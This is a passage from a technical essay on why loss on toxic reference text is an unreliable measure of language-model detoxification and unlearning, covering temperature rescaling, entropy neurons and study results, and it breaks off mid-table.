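$$\frac{dR}{db} = R\,(\bar z_{\text{toxic}} - \bar z).$$

Sharpening therefore raises the toxicity rate if toxic tokens have higher logits on average than harmless ones. This effect depends on all the toxic tokens together, whereas the effect on toxic loss depends on one reference token.

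### One prompt at three temperatures

Suppose a prompt has four possible next words: insult A with a probability of 0.5, insult B with 0.2, and two neutral words with 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.22 nats, so the threshold between expected and surprising words is a probability of 0.295. Insult A is above the threshold and insult B is below it. The table shows what happens when an edit changes only the temperature.

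| Temperature | Insult A | Insult B | Neutral words | Toxicity rate | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.118 | 0.118 and 0.029 | 85% | 0.31 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.200 and 0.100 | 70% | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.233 | 0.233 and 0.165 | 60% | 1.00 | 1.46 |

If insult B is the reference, toxic loss is misleading at both temperatures. At *T* = 0.5 the loss rises from 1.61 to 2.14 nats, which looks like suppression, but the share of insults among sampled words rises from 70 to 85 per cent. At *T* = 2 the loss falls to 1.46 nats, which looks like a more toxic model, but the share of insults falls to 60 per cent.

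With insult A as the reference, the loss moves in the right direction, falling to 0.31 when the model becomes more toxic and rising to 1.00 when it becomes less toxic. The model and the edit are the same whichever insult is the reference, so a researcher's conclusion would depend entirely on which insult was in the reference set.

Greedy decoding produces insult A at all three temperatures because scaling the logits never changes their order, so a greedy test would give a toxicity rate of 100 per cent each time. If a real edit changes the greedy output, it must have done more than rescale the logits. An unchanged output doesn't show that the edit only rescaled them, since an edit can also rearrange the less likely words and leave the top one in place.

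Top-p sampling, with the usual *p* = 0.9, widens the gap between these models. At temperatures 0.5 and 1, it excludes the least likely neutral word, which raises the toxicity rates to 88 and 78 per cent respectively. At temperature 2, the distribution is flat enough that all four words remain, so the rate stays at 60 per cent.

The two measures agree more often when toxic words are unlikely. Suppose a harmless prompt can be followed by one insult, with probability 0.02, or by one of three neutral words, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08. Flattening the distribution to *T* = 2 raises the insult's probability to 0.08 and lowers its loss from 3.91 to 2.51 nats, so both measures correctly show a more toxic model. They conflict in the first example because insults are likely as a group but the reference is not the most likely of them, a pattern more typical of toxic prompts.

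### Whole replies

When a reply takes several tokens, raising the temperature can increase toxicity over one range and reduce it over another. Suppose a model begins a hostile reply with a probability of 0.4 and a polite one otherwise, and a hostile reply ends in an insult with a probability of 0.7. The toxicity rate is 28 per cent at temperature 1. At *T* = 0.5 the model is less likely to begin a hostile reply but more likely to end it with an insult, and the rate is 26 per cent. At *T* = 2 it is more likely to begin a hostile reply but less likely to end it with an insult, and the rate is 27 per cent. Greedy decoding always chooses the polite opening, so it never produces the insult.

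Mattei and Loureiro find a similar problem with diversity. At any single position, a higher temperature always gives higher entropy. But they construct a two-token model in which lowering the temperature can increase the entropy of the whole text, because it favours a first token that leaves the second more uncertain. Their toy model has a vocabulary of only two words, and they leave open how much this matters in real language models.

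A model's confidence can also change as it writes. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared GPT-2's perplexity on web text with the entropy of the text it generated in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. The perplexity was 23.7, while the entropy was equivalent to a perplexity of 61.2, a difference of 0.95 nats per token. GPT-2 was much less confident in its own long passages than its loss on human text would suggest. An edit could likewise affect confidence differently in the model's own text than in the reference contexts, where toxic loss is measured.

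### Why ordinary text can hide the change

Over a whole text, the effect of a small change in temperature on average loss depends on the average gap between loss and entropy. If loss is above entropy on some tokens and below it on others, their effects largely cancel. Here, a model is well calibrated on a text if its average loss equals its average entropy, in which case temperature has no first-order effect on average loss.

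Ordinary training pushes models towards this state because it minimises loss, and if multiplying all the logits by some constant would reduce the loss further, training could usually find a way to do it. Braverman and colleagues prove that if you raise the probability of every sequence to the same power, rescale the results to sum to one, and choose the power that minimises the loss, the resulting model's loss equals its entropy. This procedure is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible sequences, but Mattei and Loureiro prove the corresponding result for a temperature applied at each prediction separately.

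Real models' overall confidence is already close to the level that best predicts human writing. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) calculates the temperature at which small and medium-sized models would best predict various kinds of human writing. All the estimates are near 1, with jokes at 1.1 and computer code at 0.9.

The four-word example shows how hard it can be to see a change in the average loss. Suppose the word that follows the prompt in ordinary text is insult A half of the time, insult B a fifth of the time, and so on, exactly as the model predicts. At *T* = 0.9, the average loss rises from 1.221 to 1.223 nats, which is too little to notice. The toxicity rate rises from 70 to 72 per cent, and the loss on insult B rises by 0.045 nats. Even at *T* = 0.5, where the toxicity rate reaches 85 per cent, the average loss rises by only 0.14 nats.

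A model is less likely to be calibrated on toxic references, especially if they come from a source it rarely saw in training. Suppose a model has an average entropy of 3 nats on both benign and toxic text, but its average loss is 3 nats on the benign text and 5 on the toxic text. Multiplying all logits by 1.1 then raises the toxic loss by at least 0.2 nats, because the slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier starts at 5 − 3 = 2 and increases from there. The benign loss rises only by a small second-order amount. A successful edit should also raise toxic loss and leave benign loss nearly unchanged, but this edit did nothing specific to toxic text.

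In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of overconfidence on unfamiliar text. They removed a component called LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL while retraining the model, then tested it on The Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The median loss per token barely changed, from 1.01 to 1.09 nats, but the mean rose from 2.44 to 130. The rise in the mean came from three samples containing tokens, such as tabs and control characters, that were missing from the retraining data. The model gave these tokens such low probabilities that individual losses reached the millions. If a set of toxic references included a few oddly formatted forum posts, an edit could similarly raise the set's mean loss, though by less, for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

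### How an edit can change confidence

An edit can unintentionally rescale the logits, for example through LayerNorm. Just before a model such as GPT-2 computes its logits, its internal state is a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small). LayerNorm subtracts their mean from each number and divides the result by their standard deviation. A matrix called the unembedding then converts the normalized list into one logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

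Some directions in the internal state have almost no direct effect on the logits, because the unembedding maps them to almost zero. But adding a component in such a direction still makes the state larger, so LayerNorm divides everything by a bigger number. If the component is three-quarters as large as the rest of the state and at right angles to it, the divisor rises by 25 per cent. Apart from a fixed offset, this divides all the logits by 1.25, as a temperature of 1.25 would.

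Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that models use this mechanism. They studied entropy neurons, which are last-layer units with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. To measure a neuron's influence, they replaced its activity with its average value and recorded the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the experiment with LayerNorm's divisor held constant. In GPT-2 Small, this made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

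Entropy neurons seem to work as a hedge. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's top prediction is correct, but prevents a very high loss when the model is confidently wrong. This neuron has its largest effect on repetitive text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row and, during the second copy, capped the neuron's activity at its average from the first. This reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 per cent. An edit that happened to disable this neuron could therefore sharpen the model's predictions a great deal on repeated abuse but much less on ordinary prose.

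They also discovered token-frequency neurons, which change confidence in another way. These add to each token's logit an amount proportional to the logarithm of how common the token is, or subtract it. This moves the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of words, which are a sensible fallback when the model has little else to go on. If *f*ᵥ is a token's frequency and *c* the strength of the shift, the new probability is

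$$p'_v \propto p_v\,f_v^{\,c}.$$

Unlike a change in temperature, this shift can change which token is most likely. Suppose a common insult occurs 100 times as often as a rare slur in general text. A shift with *c* = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the insult against the slur by 1.58. If the references consisted mostly of rare slurs, the model's loss on them could rise even as everyday insults became more frequent.

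Experiments on GPT-2 also show that loss is a poor measure of such changes. Baroni and colleagues fixed three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activity, which reduced the entropy by more than 3 per cent but changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. In the four-word example, a 3 per cent fall in entropy corresponds to a temperature of about 0.9 and a rise in toxicity of 2 percentage points. The effect is modest, and the result did not hold in GPT-2 XL, where removing the top three neurons affected confidence differently.

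Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium had a larger effect, lowering its average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53 nats. The removal disabled the entropy neurons completely, but that can't account for the whole change. When Baroni and colleagues disabled these neurons in a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that still had LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but its loss still differed by about 2 per cent.

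The control models, which Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary web text without removing anything, are more relevant to detoxification. GPT-2 XL's benign loss was 2.542 nats before fine-tuning and 2.540 after, while its entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.358. Fine-tuning alone had made the model more confident with almost no change in its benign loss.

Training a model to follow instructions can have much larger effects. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), models had to assign probabilities to outcomes that the prompt fully specified, such as the colour of a marble drawn from a bag. The chat versions put too much probability on one option, and their entropy averaged 0.36 to 1.19 bits (0.25 to 0.82 nats) lower than the base versions', depending on the task. The effect on calibration varies between models. According to *On the Entropy Calibration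 of Language Models* (2025), instruction tuning brought entropy closer to the loss on human text in most model families tested, but seemed to move it further away in Llama 3.

Entropy neurons probably don't explain these larger changes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified the ten clearest entropy neurons in base models and in versions trained to follow instructions. The two sets largely overlapped, and the neurons' output weights had hardly changed. Therefore, a researcher can't rule out a change in confidence just by checking that an edit has left the entropy neurons intact. The same neurons could still become more or less active after training, since these comparisons don't settle that question.

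Some methods change the temperature deliberately. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) removes unwanted material from a generative model by flattening the model's distribution and then using a classifier to steer the model away from that material. In a simulation, flattening helped when the unwanted material formed a narrow peak in the distribution, but the method worked best without flattening when the material was widely spread. A change in toxic loss after such an edit would combine the effects of the new temperature and the classifier.

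### Subtracting benign loss

Subtracting the change in benign loss from the change in toxic loss corrects for a general change in confidence only if that change affects both losses equally. The slope formula shows that, near temperature 1, the effect on each kind of text is proportional to its own gap between loss and entropy, so the two gaps must be the same. The gap will be larger for toxic references if the model assigns their tokens lower probability than those of benign text.

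The next table shows the results of applying this and two other corrections to the four-word example. Insult B is the reference, and the benign text contains the four words in the proportions the original model predicts. A positive change in loss looks like less toxicity, while a positive change in the margin looks like more.

| Measure | Change at *T* = 0.5 | Change at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rate | +15 points | −10 points |
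| Loss on insult B | +0.53 | −0.15 |
| Loss on insult B minus benign loss | +0.39 | −0.19 |
| Log-probability margin of insult B over the rarer neutral word | +0.69 | −0.35 |
| Loss on insult B after refitting the temperature | 0 | 0 |

At *T* = 0.5, subtracting benign loss removes about a quarter of the misleading rise in toxic loss. At *T* = 2, it makes the error worse, because toxic loss falls while benign loss rises. Benign loss is therefore a poor control for confidence, though it is still useful for detecting general damage to a model.

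### Comparing paired continuations

The paired continuations that Pres and colleagues use to judge steering handle a change in confidence better. At a single position, the difference in log-probability between an insult *t* and a harmless word *h* is

$$\ln p_b(t) - \ln p_b(h) = b\,(z_t - z_h).$$

The term common to both losses cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A change in temperature can't alter which of the two words is more likely, so if their order reverses, that is evidence that the edit did more than rescale the logits. The size of the margin is less informative because it is proportional to *b*. For example, Insult B starts out twice as likely as the rarer neutral word, a margin of 0.69 nats, which doubles at *T* = 0.5 and halves at *T* = 2.

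In this example the margin moves in the same direction as the toxicity rate. But if the reference insult were less likely than its harmless partner, sharpening would increase the margin in favor of the harmless word, even if it also made the model more toxic overall by raising the probability of a different, more likely insult.

With longer continuations, sharpening can even change which one is more likely. Suppose the model has only two choices at each step. The toxic continuation begins with a word that has a probability of 0.4 and ends with one that has 0.9. The harmless continuation begins with the other word, at 0.6, and ends with a word at 0.5. At temperature 1 the toxic continuation is more likely, at 0.36 against 0.30. Sharpening to *T* = 0.5 lowers the toxic opening word to 0.308 and raises the harmless one to 0.692. The toxic ending rises to 0.988, while the harmless ending stays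 at 0.5 because both choices at that step were equally likely. The harmless continuation is now more likely, at 0.35 against 0.30.

The model now assigns the harmless text a higher probability, though only the temperature has changed. This is because the common term cancels only between candidate words at the same position, and the two continuations have different contexts after their first token. Rescaling the likelihoods, as Pres and colleagues do, can remove a factor that applies equally to every continuation, but not this effect. One remedy is to use pairs that differ in a single word and compare the probabilities only at that word.

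### Refitting the temperature

A more direct correction is to undo the change in confidence before measuring toxic loss. The researcher finds the temperature that minimises each model's loss on benign text, then compares the toxic loss of the original and edited models, each at its own best temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is a convex function of *b*, so it has no false minima and a simple search will find the best value.

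If an edit does nothing but multiply every logit by a constant *k*, this correction is exact. Let $\hat b$ be the best multiplier for the original model. The best multiplier for the edited one is then $\hat b / k$, and

$$\frac{\hat b}{k} \times k\,z_v = \hat b\,z_v$$

for every token. The two refitted models give identical probabilities, and the toxic loss doesn't change.

Refitting can also reveal suppression that a change in confidence has hidden. Suppose an edit lowers insult B's logit by 1 and then halves all the logits. The loss on insult B rises by only 0.25 nats, from 1.61 to 1.86. If the researcher can recover the factor of one half from benign text, the rise after refitting is 0.86 nats, the same as from lowering the logit alone.

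Other work supports this principle. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each model's optimal temperature, because the ranking can otherwise be arbitrary. In one example, they averaged the predictions of several image classifiers. Also averaging over altered copies of each test image seemed to make the predictions worse at the default temperature, but improved them when each method was used at its optimal temperature. To avoid fitting and testing on the same images, they fitted the temperature on one half of the test set and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this with five different splits.

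However, Ashukha and colleagues studied image classifiers, and fitted and tested them on the same kind of data. Fitting on benign text and then measuring loss on toxic text goes beyond what they tested. It follows from the algebra above, but is not an established method supported by experiments.

A temperature that suits one kind of data may not suit another. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which deals with models that choose between fixed options, reports a case where a temperature fitted on synthetic questions raised the loss on a public dataset from 0.123 to 0.232 nats. The correction can still work without the best temperature for toxic text, because it needs to recover only the edit's effect on confidence. But that effect must be the same in benign and toxic text. The experiment with repeated passages suggests that it won't always be, since disabling one neuron had a very large effect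 when the text repeated itself. Researchers could check this by fitting the temperature separately on several kinds of benign text, including informal and repetitive posts from the same forum as the toxic references. If the edit changes the best temperature by very different amounts across these texts, a single correction can't account for its effect on confidence.

Refitting also can't remove a shift towards common words, because no single multiplier reproduces it. A researcher could add a second adjustable number for the strength of the frequency shift and fit both on benign text. This would be reasonable, but each added number makes the fit more likely to cancel some of the suppression the researcher wants to measure.

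Even when the correction is perfect, the refitted loss shows only whether an edit made the references less likely for reasons other than general confidence. In the last row of the table it correctly shows no such effect, yet the share of insults rose to 85 per cent in one case and fell to 60 per cent in the other. Users of the edited model at its default settings will see that change, and a developer can find it only by sampling. If the developer wants to know what the edit did to toxic text in particular, rather than what users will see, the sampling test should first match the two models' confidence.

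## What happens when both measures are taken on the same models

Most of the disagreements so far between the two measures come from constructed examples or from research on something other than toxicity. But a few researchers have measured both the loss on toxic text and the toxicity of what the same models write. Among these studies, the two measures disagreed most in the work of Li and colleagues, who used a learned mask to choose which internal connections to cut in GPT-2 Small.

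### Cutting connections in GPT-2 Small

Li and colleagues treated the model as 158 components: the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers. Each component passes its output to the later ones, which makes 11,611 connections. To cut a connection, they replaced what the receiving component gets from the sending one with a fixed value. One edit cut 12 connections and used zero as the fixed value. Another cut 84 and used the sender's average output on the training text. They chose the cuts in each edit to minimise the loss on benign text minus a multiple of the loss on toxic 4chan posts. The multiple was 0.2 for the 12-connection edit and 0.15 for the 84-connection edit.

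They compared these edits with three ways of changing the model's weights:

- Gradient ascent trains the model only to raise its loss on the toxic posts.
- Joint fine-tuning uses the same objective as the 12-connection mask but adjusts all the weights.
- Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on the toxic posts, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

In the table, toxicity is the average score, from 0 to 1, that the classifier Detoxify gave to the models' continuations of toxic prompts. The "selected" columns cover only posts on which the original model's loss was below 5 and prompts that it continued with text scoring above 0.9. The last column is the loss on ordinary text that follows a toxic passage.

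| Model | Toxic loss | Toxicity | Benign loss | Toxic loss, selected | Toxicity, selected | Benign loss after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.954 | 0.453 | 4.264 | 4.435 | 0.944 | 4.617 |
| 84 connections cut | 4.895 | 0.280 | 4.180 | 4.470 | 0.441 | 4.515 |
| 12 connections cut | 5.027 | 0.328 | 4.280 | 4.486 | 0.567 | 4.623 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.357 | 0.351 | 4.427 | 4.827 | 0.631 | 4.731 |
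| Joint fine-tuning | 11.817 | 0.009 | 4.240 | 13.020 | 0.008 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.339 | 0.015 | 15.287 | 20.980 | 0.013 | 18.415 |

Cutting 84 connections lowered the model's loss on toxic text from 4.954 to 4.895, which would suggest that the model had become slightly more toxic. But the toxicity of its continuations fell by 38 per cent, from 0.453 to 0.280.

The training objective helps to explain this, because a mask can lower it by making the model better at ordinary text, without raising toxic loss. On the held-out text in the table, the objective (benign loss minus 0.15 times toxic loss) fell by 0.075 nats after the 84-connection edit. All of that improvement came from ordinary text, since toxic loss fell when it was meant to rise. The 12-connection edit barely changed the objective, which went from 3.273 to 3.275, yet it cut toxicity by 28 per cent.

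The measures also rank the three mild edits in exactly opposite orders. Task arithmetic raised toxic loss the most and reduced toxicity the least, while cutting 84 connections did the reverse. Subtracting benign loss only partly solves the problem:

| Model | Toxic loss minus benign loss | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.690 | 0.453 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.715 | 0.280 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.747 | 0.328 |
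| Task arithmetic | 0.930 | 0.351 |

All three edits now correctly appear to suppress toxic text. But their ranking by effectiveness is still reversed, so a developer who chose by this figure would pick the least effective edit.

On the selected posts, cutting 84 connections did raise toxic loss, from 4.435 to 4.470. These posts fit the paper's definition of a behaviour better, since the original model had a low loss on them. But choosing posts for their low loss favours those that the original model happened to predict unusually well, so almost any change would tend to raise the loss on them. The three mild edits stay in the same order.

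The two drastic edits, gradient ascent and joint fine-tuning, did well on both measures. Gradient ascent did so by wrecking the model, whose benign loss of 15.287 is worse than the 10.82 it would get by giving each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability. Joint fine-tuning left benign loss intact but raised the loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage from 4.617 to 7.402. The toxicity test uses toxic prompts, so some of the apparent improvement may come from incoherent replies.

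Across all five edits, the rank correlation between high toxic loss and low toxicity is 0.5. This comes entirely from the gap between the drastic edits and the mild ones. Within each group, edits with higher toxic loss have higher toxicity. A correlation across edits of very different strengths can therefore make toxic loss look more useful than it is for choosing between edits of similar strength.

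This is one experiment on one small, old model, and the table has no margins of error. The difference in toxicity between task arithmetic (0.351) and the 12-connection edit (0.328) could be chance. With other posts, toxic loss might have risen slightly after the 84-connection edit instead of falling slightly. The more secure finding is that toxicity fell a lot without toxic loss rising substantially. The paper's text also differs from its table in two places. It gives the original toxicity as 0.458, not 0.453, and says that the 12-connection edit beats task arithmetic on every measure, although task arithmetic has the higher toxic loss.

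### Training on filtered text

Welbl and colleagues give the best evidence that the measures can agree. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and three more on filtered versions of it, which excluded documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. They measured each model's loss on held-out C4 documents grouped by toxicity, from a group scoring below 0.1 to one scoring at least 0.5. The last two columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of a model's 25 outputs was toxic.

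| Highest score kept | Documents kept | Loss, least toxic | Loss, most toxic | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Each stricter filter raised the loss on the most toxic documents and lowered the toxicity of the outputs. The strictest filter raised loss by 0.90 nats (34 per cent) on the most toxic documents but by only 0.17 nats (7 per cent) on the least toxic.

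Welbl and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with 417 million parameters, on unfiltered C4. Its overall loss was about the same as that of the most strictly filtered large model. Compared with the unfiltered large model, its loss was 0.25 nats higher on the least toxic documents and 0.29 nats higher on the most toxic. Because these increases are similar, general weakness can't explain why filtering raised loss much more on toxic documents.

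The measures probably agree here because the three filtered models differ only in how strictly the researchers applied one method, and because the changes in loss are large. Li and colleagues' mild edits came from different methods and moved toxic loss by at most 0.4 nats. Even in Welbl and colleagues' study, toxic loss would be a poor way to compare different methods. Their filter on finished outputs lowered the figure for toxic prompts to 0.31, lower than any training filter did. But they prove that if the filter counts as part of the model and accepts every text with a probability of at least 0.01, it can raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.046 nats per token. The same limit applies to the mostly noisy mixture that Theis and colleagues describe. Toxic loss would rank such a filter far behind the strictest training filter, even if the model with the output filter produced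 less toxic text.

Welbl and colleagues also used loss to test whether filtering made models worse at predicting text about and by marginalised groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68). Before filtering, tweets in African-American English had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

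One likely cause is that toxicity classifiers too often flag harmless text that mentions these groups or uses this dialect, so the filters remove it. Many toxic references, especially hate speech, mention the same groups, so a rise in toxic loss may only mean that the model has become worse at writing about them. Researchers can check by measuring loss on harmless text about those groups. A large rise is evidence of bias, but Welbl and colleagues warn that a small one doesn't rule it out, since an output filter can block every text about a group with little effect on loss.

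### Harmless text from the same source

The benign text in such comparisons should also come from the same source as the toxic text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, although they don't make the point about toxic loss. Their method, SLUNG, lets a model read toxic text during training without learning to write it.

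They started from OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text from its training collection, Dolma. They repeated the last 4 billion or so tokens of its training after replacing about 5 per cent of the text with Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. A classifier sorted the sentences in these posts by toxicity. In the masked version of SLUNG, the model can use toxic sentences to predict the text that follows, but it is not trained to predict the toxic sentences themselves. The unlikelihood version adds a penalty of −ln(1 − *p*) for each token in the most clearly toxic sentences, where *p* is the token's probability. This penalty almost disappears once *p* is small, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing the probability down.

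Wang, Finlayson and colleagues tested generation with greedy decoding on 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The model given ordinary training on the toxic posts produced significantly more toxic outputs than any other in the comparison, and the model given no added Reddit text was the least toxic. Both versions of SLUNG avoided most of the increase. A simple classifier could also tell toxic comments from harmless ones more easily using the SLUNG models' internal states than using those of the model with ordinary training.

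They measured perplexity on unseen Dolma text and on unseen harmless Reddit text, averaging over three training runs per method:

| Training | Dolma | Harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|
| No added Reddit text | not given | 18.78 |
| Harmless Reddit sentences only | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| All Reddit sentences, ordinary training | 10.83 | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | 10.82 | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 10.83 | 17.91 |

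The unlikelihood penalty applied only to toxic sentences, but it also made harmless Reddit text less likely. Perplexity on that text was 17.91, compared with 17.19 for training on harmless sentences alone, a difference of 0.041 nats per token. On Dolma, the difference was less than 0.001 nats. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's way of writing in general.

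Suppose a researcher tested this model with toxic Reddit posts as references and Dolma as the benign text. If the shift in style affected toxic and harmless posts equally, about 0.04 nats of the rise in toxic loss would come from style rather than toxicity, and subtracting benign loss would not remove it. By comparison, Li and colleagues' 12-connection edit raised toxic loss by only 0.073 nats. Their toxic text came from 4chan and their benign text from ordinary web pages, so a change in how well the model predicts forum language could account for part of the rise.

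Recent detoxification studies, such as those by Singh and colleagues and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, often use Wikipedia as the benign test text. Singh and colleagues argue that using separate datasets for toxicity and fluency keeps researchers from confusing safety improvements with changes on clean text. Wikipedia text is a reasonable check for general damage to a model, but it can miss worse performance on harmless text that resembles the toxic references in style.

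### Toxic loss as a cost instead of a goal

In the more recent *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) report both measures but treat a rise in toxic loss as a side effect. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, to respond politely to toxic news comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment. Either a toxicity classifier or one or more probes (small classifiers that take the model's internal state as input) picked the least and most toxic, and preference training taught the model to favour the least toxic reply over the most toxic. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, with and without a penalty based on the probes.

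The toxicity rate in the table is the share of toxic replies to 100 held-out comments, and toxic perplexity is measured on 1,000 held-out comments.

| Training | Toxicity rate | Toxic perplexity | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, classifier | 0.11 | 41.78 | 37.18 |
| Preference training, 1 probe | 0.14 | 41.35 | 37.03 |
| Preference training, 10 probes | 0.15 | 41.42 | 36.91 |
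| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 0.38 | 33.28 | 34.20 |
| Fine-tuning with 1 probe | 0.35 | 33.45 | 33.90 |
| Fine-tuning with 10 probes | 0.35 | 33.57 | 34.00 |

The original model had a toxicity rate of 0.22 or 0.23 and a perplexity of about 39 on toxic text. Preference training lowered the toxicity rate and raised the perplexity, while fine-tuning on toxic comments did the opposite, so the two measures agree in direction. The change in loss also seems partly specific to toxic text, since the difference between the classifier-based preference training and plain fine-tuning is 0.23 nats on toxic comments and 0.08 on WikiText.

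Wehner and Fritz use toxic perplexity to check whether training makes the model worse at fitting the comments, so they treat lower perplexity as better. They call its rise after preference training an expected side effect and attribute it to a penalty that pushes the model away from the original. That explanation is doubtful, because the penalty in this method is meant to keep the model close to the original. Li and colleagues would have counted the same rise as success.

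The agreement between the measures is encouraging but weak evidence. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. With 100 prompts, a toxicity rate of 0.23 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The measures also concern different texts. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts toxic comments, while the toxicity rate measures how often its replies to them are toxic. A model could learn to reply politely and still predict toxic comments as well as before.

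*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the two readings get mixed up. It defines detoxification as making a model give toxic sentences a low probability, but judges success by Perspective scores on the model's completions. It also describes better perplexity scores on a set of toxic sentences, especially in Hindi, as an improvement. If "better" means lower perplexity, the toxic sentences became more probable, which is a failure by the paper's own definition.

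### Answer likelihood and free answers in unlearning

Unlearning researchers report both kinds of measure more often. According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), the standard protocol for TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious people, includes the probability of the reference answer under teacher forcing and ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears, in order, in the model's answer. Both should fall if the model has forgotten the answer. But both depend on the wording of one reference, so they can agree and still be wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues found such a case, in which a writer's language returned in a rephrased answer. Scoring what a model writes avoids this problem only if the scoring method can detect the same content in other words.

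In *RepSelect* (2026), the same unlearning method does best on both likelihood and generation. The paper tests whether Llama-3.1-8B can still answer hazardous biology questions after unlearning and a deliberate attempt to reteach the material. The average probability of the correct answers was 16.8 per cent in the original model, 14.8 per cent after negative preference optimisation (NPO) and 3.8 per cent after the paper's own method. In free answers of 32 tokens, the share of the reference answer's words that reappeared fell from 28.3 per cent to 16.9 per cent with the paper's method and to 25.2 per cent with the best competitor. Overlap fell proportionally much less than probability, perhaps because even a wrong answer shares common words with the right one.

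*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results. It tests whether unlearned models can still answer harmless exam questions when the prompt also contains material related to the forgotten subject, so high likelihood and high overlap are good. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the whole correct answer and the ROUGE-L overlap of a greedy answer, for 500 questions of each kind. RMU is a method that disrupts the model's internal states on text it should forget, and RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to it.

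| Model | Log-likelihood, hazardous terms added | Log-likelihood, after hazardous question | Overlap, hazardous terms added | Overlap, after hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.52 | −10.99 | 15.00 | 27.91 |
| RA² | −8.17 | −11.00 | 16.24 | 20.99 |
| RMU | −8.30 | −14.72 | 15.25 | 18.13 |
| RMU-LAT | −39.81 | −95.42 | 9.87 | 5.48 |
| Gradient ascent | −435.88 | −472.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

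The two measures rank the four edited models in the same order on both kinds of question, but they differ on how much some of the models changed. With hazardous terms added to the question, RMU made the correct answer about 120 times less likely on a geometric average, but its written answers overlapped with the correct ones as much as before. After a hazardous question, RA² barely changed the likelihood, but the overlap fell by a quarter. An unchanged average likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee unchanged output, even when the reference answers are correct and harmless.

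Multiple-choice tests compare the model's scores for a few fixed options, so they share some of the weaknesses of reference likelihood. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on hazardous biology questions. The model chose the correct option 28 per cent of the time after NPO and 27 per cent after RMU, both close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When the models wrote their own answers, a separate language model judged that the correct option followed from 2 per cent of the responses after NPO and 16 per cent after RMU. Two other judges gave a similar gap.

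The lower figure for NPO in the generation test may come from a model that can no longer write properly, as with gradient ascent on GPT-2, rather than from cleaner removal of the knowledge. In one example, the NPO model repeated the same meaningless string of characters. NPO also lowered the scores for all four options in the multiple-choice test to similar levels, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 46 per cent, against 60 per cent for RMU.

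Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, found that likelihood and generation can even move in opposite directions. They used gradient ascent to make a small Qwen model that had learned to solve mathematics problems forget three topics. One version changed all the weights, while another changed only some of the matrices in the attention layers. The table compares the number of correct written solutions, out of 150, with the average change in log-probability per token for the reference solutions and for their short final answers.

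| Model | Correct solutions | Change on full solution | Change on final answer |
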